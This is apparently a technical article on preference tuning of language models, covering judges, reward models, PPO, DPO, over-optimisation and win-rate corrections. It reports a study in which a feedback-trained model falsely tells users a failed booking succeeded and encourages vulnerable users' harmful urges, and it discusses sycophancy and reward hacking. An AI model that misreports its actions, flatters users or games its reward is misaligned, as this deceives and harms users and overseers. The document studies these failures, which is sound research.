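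Later work suggests that people penalise doubt more than they reward certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw openings such as "I'm certain it's" from answers to hard questions about capital cities, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements just as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The paper also found a similar bias against uncertainty in datasets of human comparisons, so a model can win approval just by leaving out its doubts.

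In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were wrong in 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones. It is reasonable to be wary of a hedged answer, but it is a mistake to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer is right.

Well-placed hedges can help people catch errors. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the model messages that were wrong, and the share of these that people accepted fell from 59% to 34%. When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, some correct messages were hedged too, and acceptance did not change significantly. The first condition had only 36 wrong messages.

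All the reward models tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also favoured answers that stated high confidence, some much more than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fact-checking, expert labels and comparison with retrieved documents as remedies.

### Experts, users and AI judges

| Judge | Cost | Best at detecting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labeller | High | Ignored instructions, unclear writing, errors that a quick search reveals | Limited time and knowledge |
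| Domain expert | Highest | Plausible errors in their own field | Hard to recruit in large numbers |
| User | Free | Whether the answer met their need | No guidelines, and often no way to check |
| AI judge | Low | Breaches of written rules, across very large numbers of answers | Factual mistakes and a bias towards its own style |

Lambert estimates that a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying people to do it.

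AI judges also make errors. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 picked the better answer 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and that it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are much more capable, but they may still favour their own style. Wang and colleagues also note that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, despite having the strongest models.

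Users have one clear advantage over labellers, because they know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues accept that their labellers may have misread what some customers wanted. But a user typically presses thumbs-up before finding out whether the advice works, and may do so simply because the answer told them they were right. A labeller following guidelines has less stake in the answer, can look facts up, and can penalise a pleasant answer for being false. For similar reasons, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers.

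In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A labeller with access to the tool's log could have spotted the false claim.

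In another scenario, users told the model about harmful urges, such as a desire to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers had made these users easy to spot by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows how training can affect a model if some users reward encouragement, but it did not measure how many real users do.

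The risk also exists outside simulations. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Paid labellers offer only partial protection. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions.

### Disagreement and pooling

Suppose five annotators compare a technical explanation with a plain one. On the HelpSteer3 scale, negative scores favour the first answer and positive scores the second. Two annotators prefer the technical answer and each give −2. The other three prefer the plain one and give +2, +2 and +1.

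Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps the three scores that agree most, which here are +2, +2 and +1. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the final label is "Response 2 is better", the same label a unanimous vote of +2 would produce. The pair also passes the check for disagreement because these three scores are close together, even though the full vote was split 60/40.

Asking more people to compare the same answers measures the majority's preference more reliably, but it also makes the minority less likely to affect the label. Suppose 60% of all potential labellers prefer the plain answer. A single labeller chosen at random prefers it with probability 0.6. The chance that it wins a majority is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, with three labellers, 0.68 with five, and about 0.98 with 101.

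How much this matters depends on why people disagree, which a pooled label doesn't show. If everyone is nearly indifferent, little is lost. If the 40% are specialists who need the technical version, the same people are outvoted every time.

Evidence on how much groups of labellers differ is limited. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. This small gap suggests that the labellers had similar tastes, but they had all passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to labellers from a minority group when an answer particularly affects that group, or building models that different groups can adjust,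 though both options require someone to decide whose preferences count.

Some apparent disagreements between labellers arise because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer guidelines could resolve that difference, but not a real conflict of values.

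The same person may also rate similar answers differently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Comparisons may be more stable than ratings, as Christiano and colleagues found with robot clips.

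In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful requests, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators tended to rate requests as more harmful, but this may be partly an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is therefore unclear whether the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

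## Turning comparisons into a reward and training against it

Developers convert comparisons into scores using a statistical model of how people choose. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher, so any mistakes in the scores also shape its behaviour.

### From choices to scores

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the further apart two rewards are, the more often people choose the answer with the higher one. For answers A and B to a request x, with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B):

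P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

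A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then look for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum of penalties. For one comparison, in which a labeller chose answer y₁ over answer y₂, the penalty is:

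L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the chosen answer scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 0, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 38% and the loss is 0.97. Training changes the scores more in the second case, where the prediction was worse.

This loss handles disagreement well if the data preserve it. When 60% of labellers prefer one answer and the dataset includes all their votes, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the dataset instead pools the votes into a single label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the reward model can learn a stronger preference than the labellers had.

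Bradley–Terry also puts all answers on one scale. It implies that if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Groups of people may not choose so consistently, especially when some want brevity and others want detail.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all their pairs of answers together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one request into the same update. They also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

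A reward model can learn a lot from such data. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97% of the time when the alternative swapped the roles of the people involved. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

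### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, developers look for a language model that maximises the following quantity, averaged over requests:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to request x, and p_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second:

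KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(y | x) × ln [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the tuned model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty keeps answers close to those the reward model can score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also discourages the model from settling on a single kind of answer.

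The best possible model for this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of p* gives β ln Z(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p*). The tuned model does not affect the first term, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective.

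Tuning multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. A rare answer can become common if its reward is high enough, but an answer the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

This example uses invented numbers for a request with three possible answers. The reference model gives a plain, correct answer with probability 0.6, a fuller correct answer with probability 0.3, and a confident, flattering and wrong answer with probability 0.1. The labellers liked detail and confidence and did not notice the error, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the numerators are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

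| Model | Plain, correct | Fuller, correct | Flattering, wrong | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Best-of-12 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.38 |

From the first row to the third, the average reward triples while the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 34%. The wrong answer becomes more likely than the fuller correct one once β drops below about 0.91.

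A larger β would slow this down, but it would also limit the shift toward the fuller answer, which people are right to prefer. Correcting the reward works much better. If a fact-checker lowered the wrong answer's reward from 2 to −1, then at β = 0.5 the model would give the fuller answer 78% of the time and the wrong one less than 1%.

In the same way, a kind of answer, such as flattery, becomes more common at first only if its average reward is above the average for all answers. A reward that favours familiar phrasing makes the model's answers more alike.

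Best-of-N, in the last row, involves no training of the language model. The model draws N answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-12 returns the wrong answer whenever at least one of the twelve draws is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. It therefore grows very slowly, to about 6 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. (In the example many draws tie, so the true figure of 1.38 is a little below the formula's 1.57.)

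### How PPO approximates the solution

Nobody can compute p* directly for a real request, because Z(x) adds up every text the model could write. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, moves towards it by trial and error:

1. The current model writes answers to a batch of requests, and the reward model scores each finished answer.
2. For every token, the program subtracts β × ln(p/p_ref), using the two models' probabilities for that token. Averaged over many answers, these deductions add up to the KL penalty.
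3. A further network, the value function, estimates from the text so far how well the answer will score. The gap between the result and this estimate is the *advantage*.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO limits each step. In InstructGPT, once a token's probability had moved by 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further brought no benefit in that update.
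5. The program discards the answers, and the updated model writes new ones.

In the three-answer example, the average reward at the start is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The wrong answer comes up a third as often as the fuller correct one but is reinforced three times as strongly each time, so at first the two gain equally. Once the average reward passes 1, the fuller correct answer, which scores 1, is below average, and training starts to suppress it too, setting aside any opposing effect of the KL penalty.

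Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 answers to about 31,000 requests, with β = 0.02. At the exact solution for that β, a reward advantage of 1 would multiply an answer's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the model would give its highest-scoring answer almost every time. PPO runs stop long before they reach that solution. The length of the run and the size of each step therefore also limit how far the model changes, so it is risky to judge the strength of optimisation by β alone.

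Tuning this way also made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. The researchers reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage, with eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote.

PPO needs the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. A newer, related method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), usually does without the value function. It samples several answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025).

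### How DPO follows from the same solution

DPO avoids the trial and error by running the exact solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β ln [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the one that nobody can compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given request. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could then put the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the language model itself in place of p*:

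L = −ln σ(β ln [p(y₁ | x) / p_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln [p(y₂ | x) / p_ref(y₂ | x)])

As before, y₁ is the answer the labeller chose. The loss falls when the tuned model raises that answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the other's. Updates are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the researchers' tests, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

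The numbers in the table confirm the link. At β = 1, the probability of the fuller answer rises from 0.30 to 0.38, a log ratio of 0.23, and that of the wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.34, a log ratio of 1.23. The log ratios differ by exactly 1, the original gap in reward. With enough comparisons from the same labellers, an ideal DPO run would end with the same 34% of wrong answers, because dropping the reward model does not correct errors in the labels.

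In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, who has used DPO for several well-known open models, says it gets about 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort. That is a practitioner's estimate, but it fits with how widely developers of open models adopted DPO in 2024.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which labellers may never have compared.

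### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward over-optimisation happens when the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained summarising models with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation the labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

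The over-optimised summaries were bizarre. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on in the same style, with swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a shared flat used nearly the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about, which may be part of why they scored well.

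Measuring this carefully with people would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

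Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted the formula to values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same data did not help.

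Two things go wrong as optimisation proceeds. First, it favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better. This makes the score too optimistic, but it cannot make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model also fails on unfamiliar answers, which is the second problem. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of failure was the main cause of the decline, and had seen very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments.

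Their study used small GPT-3 models and a model as the judge, so its results don't reflect the errors people make in judging. Later work has confirmed the overall pattern and extended it to other methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, though there was no separate reward model to exploit. With weak KL penalties, the models were at their best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so the models had picked up other flaws too.

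The most useful recent result concerns how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking the best of many random draws with limited feedback. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. More optimisation helps until K reaches about ln M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and the model may be over-optimised.

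To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The highest true reward they could reach with these models closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the highest reachable reward by about 40%.

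These experiments used best-of-N and direct reweighting of sampled answers, neither of which trains a language model. The budget of ln M should not be applied directly to a PPO run, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

### Errors that persist in reward models

Since 2022, reward models have become larger and their data cleaner, but they still make systematic errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: the top scorer on the RewardBench 2 test, three recent models, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

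- **Length.** The older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.
- **Hedging.** When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.
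- **Agreement.** The researchers took questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time.
- **Position and style.** Scores varied with where the correct option stood in a list. They also correlated weakly with how closely an answer matched the writing style of particular language models.

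The hedging result matches the bias against uncertainty in human comparisons.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these errors without retraining. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal states separately over hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. They then removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The method reduced errors on length and hedging, and on position in some of the models, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, correcting for length raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

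The method failed for agreement. The reward models seem to represent agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong in much the same way, so removing one weakened the other. This matters because sycophancy is the error a developer would most like to fix easily. Style did not look like a single removable direction either. The study did not check whether language models tuned on these rewards inherit the errors, and most of its questions had answers that a program could verify. The errors may well be worse in open-ended advice, but that has not been measured.

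### Choosing β, fresh or stored answers, and when to stop

A value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a setting from one project may be far too weak or too strong in another. *InstructGPT*'s results were poor with β at 0 and at 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing β informally to bring the KL divergence into a range that looked reasonable, and using 0.02 for most runs. Measuring the divergence directly is sensible because it shows how far the model has moved.

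It is unclear how much the penalty does beyond slowing the model's divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with a KL penalty was no better than one trained without it and stopped at the same divergence, though they warned that this could depend heavily on their settings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning β improved PPO, but less than retraining the reward model as the language model changed. Both results suggest working on the reward before making fine adjustments to β.

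Developers also have to decide whether to train on stored answers or fresh ones. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these become outdated, because the model soon writes text that looks nothing like them. Its remedy is online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each request, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the next training pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies a compromise that updates the model writing the answers only after a set number of steps.

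*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews work in which fresh answers often give better results, but it still finds good reasons to use stored ones. Stored pairs are cheaper, and people can check them thoroughly. Using fresh answers also brings back the reward model and its blind spots. In the three-answer example, online DPO would label the flattering answer "chosen" whenever it appeared. It is safest to have people, or a reliable fact-checker, judge some of the fresh answers and to retrain the reward model on the results. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds improves the final quality by an amount proportional to ln k.

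The training score does not show when to stop training, so developers have to test for it. They can save the model at intervals and have people compare answers from each version. Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of comparison for different values of β. Scoring the answers with a second reward model takes less human work, but if that model was trained on the same comparisons, it probably shares the first one's errors. DPO's own statistics don't show when to stop either. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, both the loss and the accuracy with which a model ranked pairs were only weakly related to the quality of its answers among models of the same size.

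The clearest sign that a language model is exploiting the reward model is a rising score without a matching rise in human preference. Its answers may also grow longer, lose their hedges or repeat stock phrases across unrelated requests. A developer can look for some of the causes before training starts by giving the reward model pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same correct answer with and without a hedge, or the same question with and without a user's mistaken guess. If the score changes even though the facts are the same, the language model will probably learn to exploit the difference.

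## Measuring gains in helpfulness and fluency

A rising reward does not guarantee better answers, so developers also test the model with blind comparisons. A judge sees two models' answers to the same request, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better one. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins.

### Win rates and their margin of error

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues give a margin of 3 percentage points either way. This is a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true win rate in 95% of repeated trials. For a model that wins a share p of n independent comparisons, it is roughly:

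p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 500, the square root is 0.016 and the interval runs from 82% to 88%. The same n reproduces the published margin of 4 points for InstructGPT's 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. An even split over 500 comparisons has a margin of 4.4 points, so it takes far more data, about 2,400 comparisons, to tell 52% from 50%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Different judges or a different mix of requests could shift the result well outside it, and the formula makes the interval too narrow if several comparisons share a request.

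A win rate also describes a pair of models, so combining results from different pairs is risky. Ouyang and colleagues tuned another copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, the collection of research datasets that Wei and colleagues had rewritten as instructions. Against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons and the FLAN model won 30%. On a single Bradley–Terry scale, these rates imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When labellers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

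### Voters, AI judges and programs

On public voting sites, users write the requests and judge the answers. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, shows each user answers from two unnamed models and turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same method, and on its scale a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes. An 85% win rate like InstructGPT's would correspond to a lead of about 300 points. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may judge by surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as accuracy.

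Live votes are too slow and expensive to guide daily development, so developers often use AI judges. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 fixed requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each request with its own and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

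An AI judge can also look for specific faults. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built a test of 7,000 how-to requests from web pages. The judge marks a set of steps as a failure if it contains a mistake that would keep the user from reaching the goal. One model, for example, explained how to sell a share of a flat but left out the 30-day wait for the co-owners' response. On 200 examples, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time, and a small open model trained on GPT-5's verdicts agreed 80.5% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another slightly more often, 85% to 88% of the time.

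People needed training to do this well. In early trials, many annotators missed clear failures because the text read smoothly, while others treated any departure from the original web page as a failure. After Chang and colleagues improved the instructions and selected the best annotators, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A program can check some instructions without a judge, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs or no commas. These tests are inexpensive and exact, but developers can train for them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its final 32-billion-parameter Instruct version scored 88.8% on IFEval, which the developers used during development, but only 39.7% on IFBench, which they had kept unseen. Part of the gap may come from harder constraints in IFBench,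 but a high score on familiar constraints is weak evidence that a model follows instructions in general.

### InstructGPT's results

In the evaluation, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Among models of the same size, GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the SFT model, and the model trained with preference optimisation did best.

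The trial could have favoured InstructGPT, because the test requests came from customers who were using earlier versions of it and the labellers who judged the responses had helped to produce its training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced none of the training data, and found similar results. That rules out the simplest objections, although both groups of labellers came from the same two contractors.

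Labellers also marked specific faults. InstructGPT kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3, and it missed the task less often. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, such as summarising, it invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

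The evidence on truthfulness is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section the improvement is "small but significant". Both can be right only if GPT-3 seldom gave such answers. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that labellers liked so much did slightly worse than its base model, a GPT-3 of the same size.

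When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

The researchers called the losses on standard tests an "alignment tax". Preference optimisation lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and translation from French to English. Mixing in pretraining text reduced all these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on the other three tests. Increasing the KL penalty instead sharply lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

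### How a taste for length reaches the answers

Judges tend to like long answers, and each later stage of tuning can strengthen the effect. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's requests with as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time, while concise ones won 22.9%.

The preference for longer answers then enters the training data. For Olmo 3, the developers built pairs of answers either by having an AI judge choose among answers from various models or by treating a large model's answer as better than a small one's. The large model usually wrote more, so both methods favoured length. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by at least 538 tokens, roughly a page of text. Models trained on such pairs gave much longer answers.

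Reinforcement learning can exploit the same bias. When Chang and colleagues used their AI judge as the reward without controlling length, answers grew to 1.34 to 1.53 times the length of the original web instructions, and their scores rose too. The researchers treated much of the increase in scores as spurious and added a reward for staying close to the original length.

Ettinger and colleagues instead corrected the data, keeping only conversational comparison pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics tests, where long working helps, but the staff who tried it almost always preferred its shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version also scored higher than one trained without this filter. The developers suspect that a model that uses fewer tokens makes better use of a fixed length limit during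 training.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Developers can also correct the test. Dubois and colleagues fit a model that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(win) = σ(quality + φ × tanh(d) + difficulty)

The first term is the difference in quality between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because tanh levels off, additional length has less and less effect. The third term accounts for requests that are unusually hard for one of the models. Setting d to zero estimates the win rate the judge would produce if the two answers were equally long.

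Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes answers longer by one standard deviation. If φ is 0.8, the second term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the wordier model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

The correction reordered the 2024 leaderboard. The table shows six of its models, with average length in characters.

| Model | Length | Raw win rate (%) | Corrected win rate (%) |
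|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| Samba-CoE, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,420 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 |

Samba-CoE, a system that keeps the best of 16 drafts, falls from second place among these six to last, and GPT-4 rises from fifth to second. All the corrected figures are higher because the GPT-4 Turbo answers used for comparison were even longer, at 2,049 characters on average. On the full leaderboard, open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had tuned them, knowingly or not, to a judge that favoured longer answers.

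After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for brief or detailed answers, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. But if a longer answer wins because it includes something useful, the correction also removes part of that advantage.

### Formatting, readability and word choice

Arena.ai has corrected its main ranking for style since May 2025. Its model of the votes includes each answer's length and its number of headings, list items and bold passages. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies similar corrections to a French voting site, Compar:IA. In one analysis, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, which fell to 11.0% when the analysis also accounted for length and language. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds would mean winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%.

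Rankings are easy to overcorrect. The French ranking's correlation with the main international one was 0.79 uncorrected and 0.80 after correcting for formatting, but only 0.71 after correcting for all the features together. Good answers may need headings or more words, and a statistical model corrects for useful lists as well as decorative ones.

Readability formulas, which typically use word and sentence length, did little to improve predictions of votes once the model included answer length. Another measure, the share of different words within a moving window of text, captures variety of vocabulary and, unlike a simple count of different words, is nearly unrelated to answer length.

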